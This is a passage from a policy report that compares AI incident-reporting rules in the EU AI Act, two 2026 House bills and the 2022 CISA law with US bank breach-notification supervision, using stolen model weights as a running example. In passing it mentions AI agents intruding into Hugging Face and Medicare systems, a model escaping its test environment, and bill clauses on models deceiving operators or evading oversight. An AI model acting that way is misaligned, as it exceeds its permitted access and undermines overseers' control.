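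The Act does not require the AI Office to send incident reports to the police. The national authorities that may receive a copy supervise products and markets, and do not investigate crimes. The police could still learn of an incident from them, because Article 78 does not affect duties to provide information under national criminal law. French officials, for example, must tell the public prosecutor if they learn of a crime through their work. So whether a report reaches the police may depend on which country's authority receives a copy.

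Sharing information with other countries is harder, because the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information only with "regulatory authorities" in countries that have agreed to adequate confidentiality arrangements. Arnold and Llerena think the United States should use this provision, because the AI Office will receive reports that could help protect Americans. They consider the cost of setting up a shared system small compared with the benefit.

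Even with an agreement, it is unclear which American agency would receive the information. The FBI is a police force, and the Super Intelligence Force had only begun to design a reporting process by November. The FTC is a regulator, but it is investigating the same developers. A company in San Francisco could therefore have to tell EU officials that someone had stolen its weights, while no law required anyone to tell the US government.

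### Objections from companies and campaigners

Industry's most common complaint is that the duty is vague. DLA Piper reports broad criticism of the Act's definition of a serious incident for leaving many terms undefined or poorly explained. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* similarly criticizes the Code for leaving open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The RubyGems case suggests that these criticisms are right.

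The Commission has answered only part of this complaint. On 4 November 2025 it published a reporting template with fields based on the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The template helps a developer write a report, but not work out whether it has to report. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) also issued draft guidance on serious incidents, but it covers a separate duty, under Article 73, for high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring, and expressly excludes the duty in Article 55.

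Meta objected to the Code itself. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He has a point about stolen weights, because the Code's list seems to go further than the Act's definition. But that is a better argument for improving the Act than for leaving such thefts unreported. The Commission responds to companies that stay out of the Code with the closer scrutiny described in its guidelines.

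Campaigners worry that the rules will miss incidents involving many agents. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* argues that the draft guidance focuses on single failures by single agents and assumes each harm has one simple cause. The authors had told the Commission in a consultation that this was a loophole. Minor actions by several systems may add up to serious harm, and no developer may see enough of it to know that it should report.

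The Code handles this a little better than the draft guidance, because it covers indirect causes and calls for developers to describe related patterns. It would probably have worked for Hugging Face, where all the agents belonged to OpenAI. It would work less well for an incident involving several companies' agents, because each company would see only its own records. The AI Office could compare the companies' reports, but only if at least some of them had judged their own part serious enough to report.

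Some lawmakers and legal experts want to know whether the Act needs updating to cover models still in testing. Virkkunen answered publicly that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission would take all necessary steps to enforce the Act. But enforcement can't settle whether the Act applies to an unreleased model. If OpenAI or Anthropic challenged a fine by arguing that it doesn't, the EU's courts would have to decide, and other developers might wait for the ruling before reporting similar incidents.

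## How banks report computer breaches to their supervisors

American supervisors have been questioning banks about security incidents for decades, while the AI Office began questioning AI developers about theirs only in 2026. Banks' experience is therefore the best evidence of what happens when companies must report their own failures to a regulator over many years. Unlike a suspicious activity report, a breach notice concerns the bank itself, and it goes to officials who can inspect and penalise the bank.

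### One breach and three American deadlines

Suppose criminals break into a bank's computers on a Monday morning and lock the systems that handle payments. By 5 pm the bank has established that most customers will be unable to reach their money for at least a day. The bank has a New York charter, and its shares trade on a stock exchange.

It must tell its main federal supervisor as soon as possible, and within 36 hours of determining that the incident is serious enough to report. That gives it until 5 am on Wednesday. For a bank with a New York charter, the supervisor is the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Banks with a national charter report to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The three agencies adopted the rule together, and banks have had to comply since May 2022. *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking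 Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (Federal Register, 2021) explains the agencies' choices and answers several objections that AI developers now raise.

New York's Department of Financial Services allows 72 hours, so the bank has until 5 pm on Thursday. The state adopted its cybersecurity rule in 2017 and tightened it in 2023. A company must now update the department as it learns more, and must report any ransom payment within 24 hours. If a company has to report an incident to another government body, it generally has to report it to New York too, so a bank that has to notify its federal regulator will usually have to notify the state as well.

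The bank must also tell its investors. Under a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, a listed company must file a public notice within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. It can't delay that decision unreasonably. If the bank decides on Wednesday, it must file by the following Tuesday.

The company can delay the public notice only if the Attorney General determines that the notice would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and informs the SEC in writing. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. After hackers copied the call and text records of nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers in April 2024, the Justice Department approved two delays, and AT&T told the public in July. The bank's notice to its supervisor needs no such exception because it is confidential and doesn't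 warn the attacker.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial companies since January 2025, requires faster and more extensive reporting. A company must notify its financial supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It must then send a fuller report within 72 hours of that notification, and a final report within a month after that.

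| Rule | Recipient | What starts the clock | First deadline | Content of the first notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bank rule | Main federal supervisor | Determining that a reportable incident happened | 36 hours | Nothing specific |
| New York | Department of Financial Services | Determining that a reportable incident happened | 72 hours | The department's online form |
| SEC | The public | Deciding that the incident is material | 4 business days | Nature, scope, timing and likely impact |
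| EU | Financial supervisor | Classifying the incident as major | 4 hours | A standard form, with two later reports |

The American deadlines start only after the company has reached a conclusion about the incident, so companies can have more time to report than the deadlines suggest. The EU's 24-hour limit leaves less room for delay, although a company that recognises an incident as major only later has four hours from then to report it.

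### Banks object more to the public notice than to the confidential one

The SEC's rule is less settled than the other two American rules. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, asked for comments on reforming the commission's disclosure requirements. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association and four other groups asked the SEC to abolish the four-day notice. They also suggested that the SEC use the definition of an incident in the bank supervisors' rule if it kept its other cybersecurity disclosures.

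The SEC had not acted on the request by the summer. In July, WilmerHale (2026) listed four recent SEC proposals, none about breaches, and in September CNA described the four-day rule as still in force.

The bank supervisors' rule has met much less resistance. When the three agencies proposed it, they received 35 comments, and only four opposed it. Banks seem to accept having to tell a supervisor within 36 hours, but they don't want to tell the public a few days later. They have some reason to worry, because a public deadline gives criminals another way to put pressure on a victim. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that its victim, the lending-software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack, even though the SEC's rule had not yet taken effect.

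AI developers might react similarly. A law requiring them to notify a regulator confidentially would probably be easier to pass and enforce than one requiring them to announce every serious breach.

### Why the first notice can be one sentence long

The federal rule doesn't specify what form the notice must take or what it must contain. A bank can telephone or email its supervisor and say only that a reportable incident has occurred. The agencies considered allowing 72 hours, as New York does, and one commenter wanted five business days for smaller banks. The agencies kept the limit at 36 hours because a bank doesn't need to analyse anything before giving notice.

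These reports contain so little information that they leave little room for error, which addresses most of the Frontier Model Forum's concern that a short deadline produces unreliable reports. The agencies said they generally don't expect to take action against a bank that sends a notice by mistake, and they encourage banks to ask if they are unsure.

Early notice lets supervisors judge whether the bank is in danger, arrange technical help through the Treasury, and warn other banks. If three banks report problems with the same supplier on the same morning, the supervisor may understand the problem before any of the banks does.

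The agencies kept the number of notices down by defining the incidents narrowly. A "computer-security incident" must have caused actual harm to a computer system or to the information in it. Near misses therefore don't count. A bank has to report such an incident only if it has materially disrupted or degraded one of the following, or is reasonably likely to:

- the bank's operations, or its services to a material share of its customers
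- a line of business whose failure would cost the bank a material amount of revenue, profit or value
- an operation whose failure would threaten the financial stability of the United States.

The original proposal would have required banks to report incidents that "could" materially disrupt their operations. Banks objected that almost any incident could, and the agencies changed the wording to "reasonably likely to". The agencies expected roughly 150 notices a year from the whole industry, whereas FinCEN receives millions of suspicious activity reports a year.

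The duty to report an incident doesn't depend on what caused it. A failed software upgrade that locks out customers counts just as much as an attack. The same approach would suit AI incidents that nobody intended, like the one at Hugging Face.

The rule also covers suppliers. If a company that runs a bank's software has an incident likely to disrupt the service for four hours or more, it must tell the affected banks as soon as possible. Many AI developers likewise train and run models in other companies' data centres. A duty that applied only to developers would not require a cloud company that noticed an intruder near a model's weights to tell the developer promptly.

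The agencies note in the Federal Register that they expect a bank to contact law enforcement, as well as its supervisor, if an incident may be criminal. American banks have therefore long been expected to report such incidents to both, as many people want AI developers to do.

### Why banks talk to their examiners

A one-sentence notice is useful only if the supervisor can find out the details. At the largest banks, some examiners work on the premises all year. They know the systems and the people who run them, and can ask to see the records the morning after a notice arrives. Examiners visit smaller banks only periodically.

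The information that passes between a bank and its examiners is called confidential supervisory information. The public generally can't obtain it through freedom-of-information requests, and the bank may not publish it. The OCC's regulations treat it as the agency's property. A bank can also show its supervisor a lawyer's confidential advice without losing the right to withhold it from others. A bank's engineers can therefore write that a password was weak without disclosing that statement to everyone who might sue.

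This protects the bank from outsiders but not from the supervisor, which can use whatever it reads. Banks have other reasons to be open. Obstructing an examination is a crime, and the examiners will return. Supervisors also deal with many faults privately, by giving the bank a list of things to fix, so a bank that admits a problem early can reasonably hope to avoid a public penalty.

The process is laborious for banks. In a letter published by SIFMA (2025), a securities industry association, four trade groups told the Treasury secretary that banks receive an average of 100 requests for information before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it. They said a quarter of these repeat other agencies' requests. The groups want fewer examinations, so their figures may be high, but a frontier developer under the same system could expect a similar number of requests.

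Confidentiality also hides the supervisor's mistakes. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings against it, about three times as many as similar banks. Depositors couldn't know this, and the supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems in time. An AI regulator that received frank reports in secret could fail in the same way. It should at least have to publish how many problems it has found and how long they have stayed open.

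### From a notice to a fine

After a bank reports a breach, the supervisor may simply call to ask how the repairs are going. If the incident suggests a wider weakness, the supervisor can examine the relevant systems and order changes. In serious cases, it issues a public order or a fine.

Capital One went through nearly all of this process while the FBI pursued the thief. In July 2019 an outsider told the bank that someone had copied the data of about 100 million Americans from its cloud storage. The bank contacted the FBI, which arrested Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, twelve days after the tip. A jury convicted her in 2022.

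The OCC found that Capital One had moved its systems to the cloud without properly assessing the risks, that its internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses, and that its board had not held managers to account for the weaknesses the auditors did find. In August 2020 the OCC fined the bank $80 million and ordered it to improve its controls. It lifted the order two years later.

This is the clearest example of why reporting to the police and reporting to a regulator aren't substitutes for each other. The FBI found Thompson in less than two weeks and had no reason to read the bank's audit reports. The OCC couldn't have arrested anyone, but it spent three years addressing the conditions that had let her in. Nobody publicly did the same at Google after the Ding case.

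### What an examination found at a mortgage lender

Capital One could hardly have kept its breach quiet, since an outsider already knew about it. Residential Mortgage Services, a Maine lender licensed in New York, could more easily have kept quiet about its own. On 5 March 2019 an employee clicked a link in a fraudulent email, and an intruder got into her mailbox. According to JD Supra, it frequently contained loan applicants' Social Security and bank account numbers.

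The company didn't properly investigate what the intruder could have read, and it didn't report the breach to New York's Department of Financial Services. A year later the department began a routine examination. During the examination, the company filed its annual certificate stating that it complied with the state's cybersecurity rule, according to Regulation Tomorrow.

The examiners then discovered the breach themselves. Willkie's *New York State Department of Financial Services imposes $1.5 million penalty* (2021) dates the discovery to July 2020, while Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Issues Second Enforcement Action Under Cyber Rules* (2021) dates it to around September. By either date, the company had gone well over a year without reporting the breach. In March 2021 it agreed to pay $1.5 million for failing to report or investigate the breach and for other violations.

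The company missed the reporting deadline, and nobody noticed until officials with a right to see its records examined them. Even then, the officials took at least four months to notice. An AI reporting law without examinations would depend on whistleblowers, victims and journalists to expose a company that stayed silent.

The certificate helped too. A company may convince itself that it need not report a particular incident, but a senior person is less likely to sign a statement that everything is in order when an examiner may check it. AI laws could easily require a similar certificate.

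The same New York department will house the state's new AI office, but the penalties that office can impose will be smaller. After a breach of one employee's mailbox, the mortgage lender paid more than the $1 million maximum for an AI developer's first violation, although its penalty covered several failures.

### Hackers read the supervisor's email

Banks tell their supervisors about their own weaknesses, so an intruder who wants to attack many banks has good reason to start with the supervisor. From about May 2023, hackers used an account with administrator-level access to read email at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank supervisor. They had access to roughly 148,000 messages before Microsoft noticed unusual activity and told the agency on 11 February 2025. The OCC confirmed the intrusion the next day and shut the account down.

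The OCC (2025) wrote in its first public statement, on 26 February, that there was "no indication of any impact to the financial sector". By 8 April it had read enough of the messages to tell Congress that the hackers had accessed highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks (OCC, 2025). Its acting head admitted "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". The OCC (2025) wrote to bank chief executives on 14 April, 61 days after it had confirmed the intrusion.

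Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that some banks learned from the press how serious the breach was. The banks had regularly given the OCC reports on their cyber defences and weaknesses. Some had also passed on the contents of National Security Letters, secret government demands for information that can identify the targets of terrorism and espionage investigations. At the time of the report, the OCC had not told the banks whether the stolen emails included any of this material, and it was unclear who the hackers were.

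JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending information to the OCC electronically. Bank of America did too, according to media reports cited by Sagalow (2025). Citigroup, which an OCC order had placed under tighter oversight, kept sending it. OCC examiners could still see what they needed inside the banks, so supervision continued, but less conveniently.

David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, called the banks' refusal a "fundamental breakdown of the examination authority". Carleton Goss, another former OCC lawyer, told Sagalow that the banks' position wasn't crazy, since they also owe confidentiality to others. Goss seems closer to the truth, because the banks still let examiners in and only stopped sending copies to a system that hackers had been reading for 21 months.

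In their letter, the trade groups pointed out that the OCC took far longer to explain its breach than the 36 hours it gives banks to report one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the rule requires a bank only to report that an incident has happened, and the OCC did that publicly after two weeks. But two weeks is still too long, and the first statement was falsely reassuring. According to SIFMA, some local examiners kept asking banks to submit sensitive data through the usual channels while headquarters was investigating.

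The supervisors took more than a year to change their procedures together. In July 2026 the three agencies announced that examiners could review the most sensitive material at the bank instead of copying it onto government systems. The bank's managers first identify what they consider highly sensitive. Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026) gives the examples of network diagrams and detailed results of penetration tests, in which a bank hires people to try to break in.

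The agencies also promised to tell affected banks about a material breach of confidential supervisory information within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026). Banks have half as long, 36 hours, to report a breach to their supervisors.

Banks want stricter limits on sharing sensitive data with supervisors than the supervisors have adopted. PYMNTS's *BPI Urges New Safeguards for Sharing Sensitive Financial Data With Regulators* describes a framework from the Bank Policy Institute, the lobby group for large banks, that recommends screen sharing, spoken briefings and systems that record what an examiner opens. The institute argues that some details, such as full network diagrams, should never leave the bank. American Banker's *Regulators tighten handling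 of sensitive exam data* notes that supervisors may still demand sensitive material for an examination.

### Where to keep AI developers' secrets

The risk would be greater with AI. The OCC supervises more than 1,000 banks, and a hacker who learns one bank's weaknesses learns little about most of the others. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a single mailbox at an AI regulator could contain instructions for stealing nearly all of those models. For a hostile government, that mailbox would be at least as attractive a target as any one developer.

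This is a serious objection to sending detailed reports to a regulator, but the reports would be no harder to steal from law enforcement. In 2020 hackers, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence, got into email accounts at 27 federal prosecutors' offices.

It would be better to separate the warning from the evidence. The first notice of the theft in the example could give the model's name, the approximate time and a telephone number, without explaining how the intruder got in. The regulator's staff could then study the intrusion at the developer's office and take away only their conclusions. The developer should be able to give the first notice by telephone, as banks can, because an intruder who has reached the weights may also be reading the company's email.

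A bank's argument for keeping everything on its own systems is weaker for a developer whose model weights have just been stolen. The intruder may still be inside the developer's systems, and the company might alter or delete records, either deliberately or as a matter of routine. It would be safer to put a copy of the evidence on a machine with no network connection and seal the copy so that the developer couldn't change it without the regulator's knowledge.

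Spoken briefings alone wouldn't be enough either, because a regulator that got only summaries would depend on what the developer chose to include, as the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack did. The regulator needs a right to see all the information about a breach, even if it keeps very little of it.

The regulator should also have to tell developers about its own breaches by a fixed deadline. The bank supervisors accepted such a requirement only after they had lost their banks' trust. Congress or a state could write one into an AI law from the start.

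### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Banks accept supervision partly because in return they get the licence they need to operate and access to deposit insurance and emergency loans. An American AI developer needs no licence to train a model, and a regulator would have nothing comparable to offer or withdraw. It would have to rely on fines and orders, and on giving useful warnings often enough that developers had a reason to report breaches.

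Bank supervisors also know far more about banks than an AI regulator would know about AI developers. They have decades of records showing which weaknesses lead to losses, and they can compare one bank with hundreds of similar ones. An AI regulator could compare perhaps six companies, which use different hardware and guard their methods closely. It would have few past thefts to learn from and no settled view of how well a developer should protect its model weights. Its first examiners would often have to rely on a company's own engineers to explain what good defences look like.

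The OCC has to spread its examiners over more than a thousand institutions, so many institutions see an examiner only occasionally. There are so few frontier developers that an agency could station two or three examiners at each one with a staff smaller than a single large bank's security department. Hiring them would be harder, because the people best able to examine a developer can earn much more working for one.

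A bank can also repair more of the damage from a breach than an AI developer can. It can replace a stolen card, restore a locked system from a backup and sometimes recover a payment. After a model's weights are stolen, nobody can be certain of having found every copy. Early notice to a bank supervisor may stop one bank's trouble from spreading through the financial system. Early notice of stolen weights may likewise protect other developers, but it cannot reverse the first developer's loss.

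For AI, examinations are therefore more useful than breach notices. The breach at the mortgage lender would have stayed secret without an examination. Capital One's weaknesses had existed for years before anybody exploited them, so an examiner who asked the right questions in 2018 could have done more for the bank's customers than any notice in 2019. Legislators have found the reporting rule the easiest part of bank supervision to copy, however, because it is short and costs little.

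### The example theft under a 36-hour rule

If Congress applied the bank supervisors' rule to AI developers unchanged, the rule would probably miss the example theft. Copying the weights harms the confidentiality of information, so the theft would count as a computer-security incident. But a developer would have to report it only if it was reasonably likely to disrupt or degrade the business. After the theft, the model still answers customers' questions and the company still earns money from it. The regulator could argue that a stolen copy would eventually drive customers away, but the rule's text better supports the developer's position that it doesn't have to report.

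The definition makes sense for banks, whose supervisors mainly fear that payments will stop. Other rules cover theft of customer data that doesn't interrupt service. The EU's financial rules are closer to what is needed for AI, because under them a malicious intrusion that may lead to a loss of data can count as a major incident even if every service keeps running.

The SEC's rule fits the theft no better. A company as large as Google could argue that losing one model's weights would hardly affect its profits, especially if the thief was a foreign intelligence service with no plans to compete for customers. The theft might still matter a great deal to national security. If the company did consider it material, a filing within four business days could alert the thief while the FBI was still looking for the copy. The Attorney General would then have good grounds to approve a delay.

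An AI rule should therefore borrow the bank supervisors' 36-hour deadline and short notice, but name the copying of weights as a reason to report. The deadline should also start running earlier than it does for banks, which have a reasonable amount of time to determine what has happened before the 36 hours begin. Payment failures are obvious, but a developer may see only a large transfer to an unfamiliar server and need weeks to prove what was in it. New York's AI law handles this better because its deadline can start when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

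Suppose a developer notices such a transfer on Friday evening, and by noon on Saturday its engineers think the transfer probably contained the weights. The developer would have until midnight on Sunday to call the regulator. If the engineers were wrong, it would call again on Tuesday to withdraw the notice, and nobody would punish it for the mistake.

On Sunday night the regulator could ask the other developers to look for transfers to the same server, without naming the company that was robbed. It could also help the company reach the server's operator. But it couldn't get a warrant to seize the server, and a seizure might recover the weights only before the thief makes another copy. The company should therefore call the FBI on Saturday, as soon as it suspects the theft.

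## Federal limits on using a report against the company that filed it

Bank supervisors can use a breach notice against the bank that sent it. But the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which covers industries such as energy, health care and information technology, stops regulators from penalising a company on the basis of its own report. Those reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian part of the Department of Homeland Security. Two House bills from 2026 would make AI developers report too, but only one has a similar restriction on how reports can be used.

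### Why the FBI objected to the 2022 Act

Under the 2022 Act, a company must report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA helps organisations defend their networks but can't arrest anyone.

In early March 2022, after the Senate had approved this arrangement, the Justice Department and the FBI publicly objected. Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, told Politico that the bill "leaves one of our best tools, the FBI, on the sidelines". The FBI wanted to receive the reports at the same time as CISA, arguing that its agents could be at a victim's office within hours and needed fresh evidence to trace hackers. It also complained that the bill's legal protections covered reports to CISA but not calls to the FBI, so a cautious lawyer might tell a client to speak only to CISA.

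Congress kept CISA as the only direct recipient. But the Act that President Biden signed on 15 March requires CISA to pass each report within 24 hours to the federal agencies the president selects, and lets those agencies use the reports to investigate and prosecute the hackers. The FBI also has to tell CISA within 24 hours if a victim calls the FBI.

This answers most of the FBI's objection. But a company that used its full 72 hours could still leave the FBI uninformed for four days, which is a long time if somebody has copied a model's weights. The FBI was defending its own role, but it was right about the legal protections. If the law protects reports to one agency but not to another, companies have a reason to avoid the unprotected one.

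### What officials may do with a report to CISA

The Act protects a company that reports in four ways:

- No federal, state or local regulator may use information that it got solely from the report to regulate or penalise the company.
- Nobody can use the report, or papers created only to prepare it, as evidence in court, or demand them from the company during a lawsuit.
- Nobody can sue the company for having filed the report.
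- The report is exempt from federal and state public-records requests.

The use restriction does not apply to a regulator that agrees to accept the CISA report in place of a separate report to the regulator. Congress presumably wanted to reward agencies that spare companies a second filing.

A company that doesn't report can lose the protection. CISA can ask it for information and, if it doesn't answer within 72 hours, issue a subpoena. CISA may then give what it learns from the subpoena to prosecutors or regulators, who can use it against the company. The Act sets no fine for missing the deadline, so losing the protection is the main sanction. This is a good way to reward prompt reporting, but it works only if CISA finds out that there was something to report.

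### Unfinished rules and a smaller agency

Nobody has to report under the 2022 Act until CISA's detailed rules take effect. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and set a new target of May 2026. In November 2026, the Super Intelligence Force discussed how to get companies to disclose attacks, the same problem Congress had passed the Act to solve.

The proposed rules would probably cover the example theft. They apply to most companies that are in the listed industries and too big to count as small businesses, and a frontier developer would probably qualify as an information technology company. Reportable incidents include a "substantial loss of confidentiality" of an information system, even if no one is injured, no personal data is stolen and service isn't interrupted. The developer could argue that losing one file isn't substantial, but that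 would be hard to argue about its most valuable file.

The proposal would work less well when a developer's own model causes the incident, because the duty to report falls on the organisation whose systems were attacked. After the July break-in, Hugging Face might have had to report, but OpenAI would not have had to report what its agents did there. Victims that never noticed an intrusion, including two of Claude's, would have reported nothing.

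CISA expected more than 210,000 reports by 2033 from about 316,000 organisations. Its staff then fell from about 3,400 to about 2,400 in 2025. Someone there would have to spot a report of stolen frontier model weights among thousands of reports about locked hospital computers. This is a good reason to give AI developers a separate channel, which both House bills would create at the Department of Commerce.

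### The two House bills side by side

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a 16-page U.S. House bill by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, deals only with reporting. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a 74-page House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, also covers audits, emergency orders and state laws. The table compares both with the 2022 Act.

| | 2022 Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
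|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | CISA | Secretary of Commerce | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Usual deadline | 72 hours | 7 days, or less if Commerce decides | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger | No special deadline | Faster report to Commerce | 24 hours, to law enforcement |
| Weights copied, nobody hurt | Probably covered by the proposed rules | Covered | Covered |
| Attempted theft of weights | Not covered | Covered if it had a credible prospect of success | Covered only if the intruder got access to the weights |
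| Near misses | Not covered | Some covered | No separate category |
| Public-records exemption | Yes | Yes | Not for incident reports |
| Use restriction | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | None |
| Penalty for not reporting | Subpoena and loss of protection | Up to $2 million a day | Up to $1 million a day |

The daily penalties would make failing to report much more expensive than it is under the state laws. A developer that hid a theft for a year could owe up to about $362 million under the FRONTIER Act and $716 million under Moran's bill.

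### Moran's bill protects the company

The AI Incident Reporting Act would give Commerce 180 days to decide which models and developers are dangerous enough to cover. A covered developer would then have to report certain incidents within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that they had happened. These include unauthorised access to weights, theft of weights, and signs that a model is trying to deceive its operators, evade oversight or get into systems without permission.

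The developer would also have to report some dangerous abilities before anyone used them, such as a model's ability to give serious help with a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. A police report would make little sense in such a case, because nobody would have done anything wrong.

Under this definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare intrusion. The bill doesn't require that the model deceive its developer, which was the biggest obstacle under California's law. The bill does exempt behaviour that a developer elicits "solely through an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior", but only if the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in ordinary use. That exemption wouldn't cover the Medicare intrusion, because the agent wasn't being tested.

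The clause on model behaviour may be too broad. It covers even failed attempts by a model to get round a safeguard, which agents in training make constantly. The bill directs Commerce to avoid undue burdens, so the department could set a sensible threshold in its rules.

The near-miss clause is narrower, requiring a developer to report a near miss only if serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it. For example, an intruder's attempt to download the weights would count if it failed because his disk was full. This is a good test because it covers the cases in which the defences failed and the company was lucky.

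Each report must identify, as far as the developer knows, the attacker, the method and the safeguard that failed. The Commerce Department can share the report with intelligence agencies and police, but the report's protections still apply after it is shared. The FBI could use the report to find and prosecute the thief, because the restriction only prevents its use against the developer that filed it.

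Nobody could use the report as evidence against that developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. No federal, state or local government could use the information in it to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. The bill makes three exceptions:

1. Agencies may use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety.
2. Commerce may use it to enforce the duty to report.
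3. The company remains liable for the incident itself if somebody can prove the case with information obtained independently of the report.

The exception for independent evidence could cause trouble. The Supreme Court held in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) that if the government forces a witness to testify under immunity and later prosecutes that witness, it must prove that its evidence came from somewhere else. If courts read Moran's bill the same way, an FTC lawyer who had seen a developer's report might struggle to show that her questions didn't come from it, so the FTC might prefer not to see the reports. Courts might be less strict, since *Kastigar* protects a constitutional right that companies don't have, but the bill should settle the matter.

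The bill also has a gap that the 2022 Act avoids. Commerce could inspect records and issue subpoenas to check whether a developer had hidden an incident. But it is unclear whether records the developer handed over under subpoena would count as information "submitted under this section". If they did, a company that hid a theft until investigators arrived would get some of the same protection as one that reported it within the week.

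The protection also has limits. It covers the company but not its employees, so a security chief in Joseph Sullivan's position could still face charges. And if a report describes an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, Commerce must within 48 hours tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, who can't fine the company but can summon its chief executive to a televised hearing.

### The FRONTIER Act protects almost nothing

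The FRONTIER Act uses the state laws' categories of critical safety incident but removes the requirement that a theft of weights or a loss of control cause death or injury. It covers every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it allows fines against small developers as well as large ones. Any unauthorised access to weights counts as an incident, including access by an engineer who was only curious.

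The duty to tell the police within 24 hours works better in the federal bill than in the state laws. If terrorists stole a model's weights and announced plans to use them, the theft would already be a critical safety incident, so the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within a day. But the bill requires a report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours "except as provided" in the clause on imminent danger. A developer could read this to mean that it has to tell only the police in an emergency. Obernolte and Trahan could prevent that reading by adding the word "also".

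The bill places no limits on using a report against the company that filed it. As in California, a theft may show that a large developer didn't follow its own published security framework, so the report could be the best available evidence against the developer. The US Attorney General could sue it for up to $1 million a day, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports.

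The bill's confidentiality rules are inconsistent. The Under Secretary must limit access to people with a specific need to know, but every state attorney general could ask for copies of every report without showing such a need. The bill permits rules for sending the copies securely but has none for how states store them, so a hacker looking for ways to break into AI companies could target the state office with the weakest security.

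The bill's public-records exemption covers only material from independent assessments, which is in a different section from the duty to report incidents. Federal officials could probably withhold most of an incident report anyway, because the Freedom of Information Act already exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Whether states could withhold their copies would depend on fifty different public-records laws. Moran's bill overrides those laws. Leaving incident reports out of the exemption looks like an oversight, since the sponsors clearly intended the reports to be confidential.

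At least one of the bill's sponsors seems not to have had confidentiality in mind. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Erin Houchin said of a model's recent escape from its developer's test environment, "This is exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." Under the bill, the public would learn of such an incident through an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2028, unless the company or someone else announced it.

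The FRONTIER Act would give the government much more power than Moran's bill once a report has arrived. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment of any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Private auditors licensed by the government would carry out the assessment, with access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and recommend repairs. The company would have 14 days to describe what it would do, and the auditors would then have seven days to judge whether that plan was enough.

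The bill doesn't clearly require the company to make the repairs, though the Under Secretary's rules might. It does let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent risk of catastrophe. An order could restrict a developer's work until the developer put particular security measures in place. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

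### The example theft under each bill

In the earlier example, a developer concludes at noon on Saturday that someone has probably copied its weights. The FRONTIER Act would give it until noon on Tuesday to tell the Under Secretary. Moran's bill would give it until the following Saturday, unless Commerce had set a shorter deadline. That bill would require faster reporting of an ongoing risk of serious harm, which stolen weights arguably are, but it doesn't say how much faster.

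Moran's bill would allow seven days to report, which is too long for this kind of incident because the thief could use the same method on another developer in that time. But his bill would produce a more useful report than the FRONTIER Act, because the developer would have to describe the attacker's method and could do so without creating evidence against itself. The FRONTIER Act requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, although the Under Secretary could ask for more by regulation.

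A month later, the position would be reversed. The FRONTIER Act could put auditors inside the company to check why nobody had stopped the transfer, whereas Moran's bill would give Commerce a candid account of the failure but no clear power to make the company act on it.

An emergency order would be poorly suited to dealing with the theft. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers the way a developer stores a model, but the power to issue orders covers only development, deployment and internal use. The Secretary could stop the developer from training its next model in an insecure data centre, but couldn't directly order it to secure the weights it already had.

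### The argument for a use restriction

The case for barring regulators from using a report against the company that filed it depends on four claims:

1. Companies that expect punishment will report fewer incidents, or reveal less about them.
2. The information lost in this way is worth more to the public than the penalties would have been.
3. A legal restriction would reassure companies enough to change what they do.
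4. Officials can still do everything important without using the report against the company.

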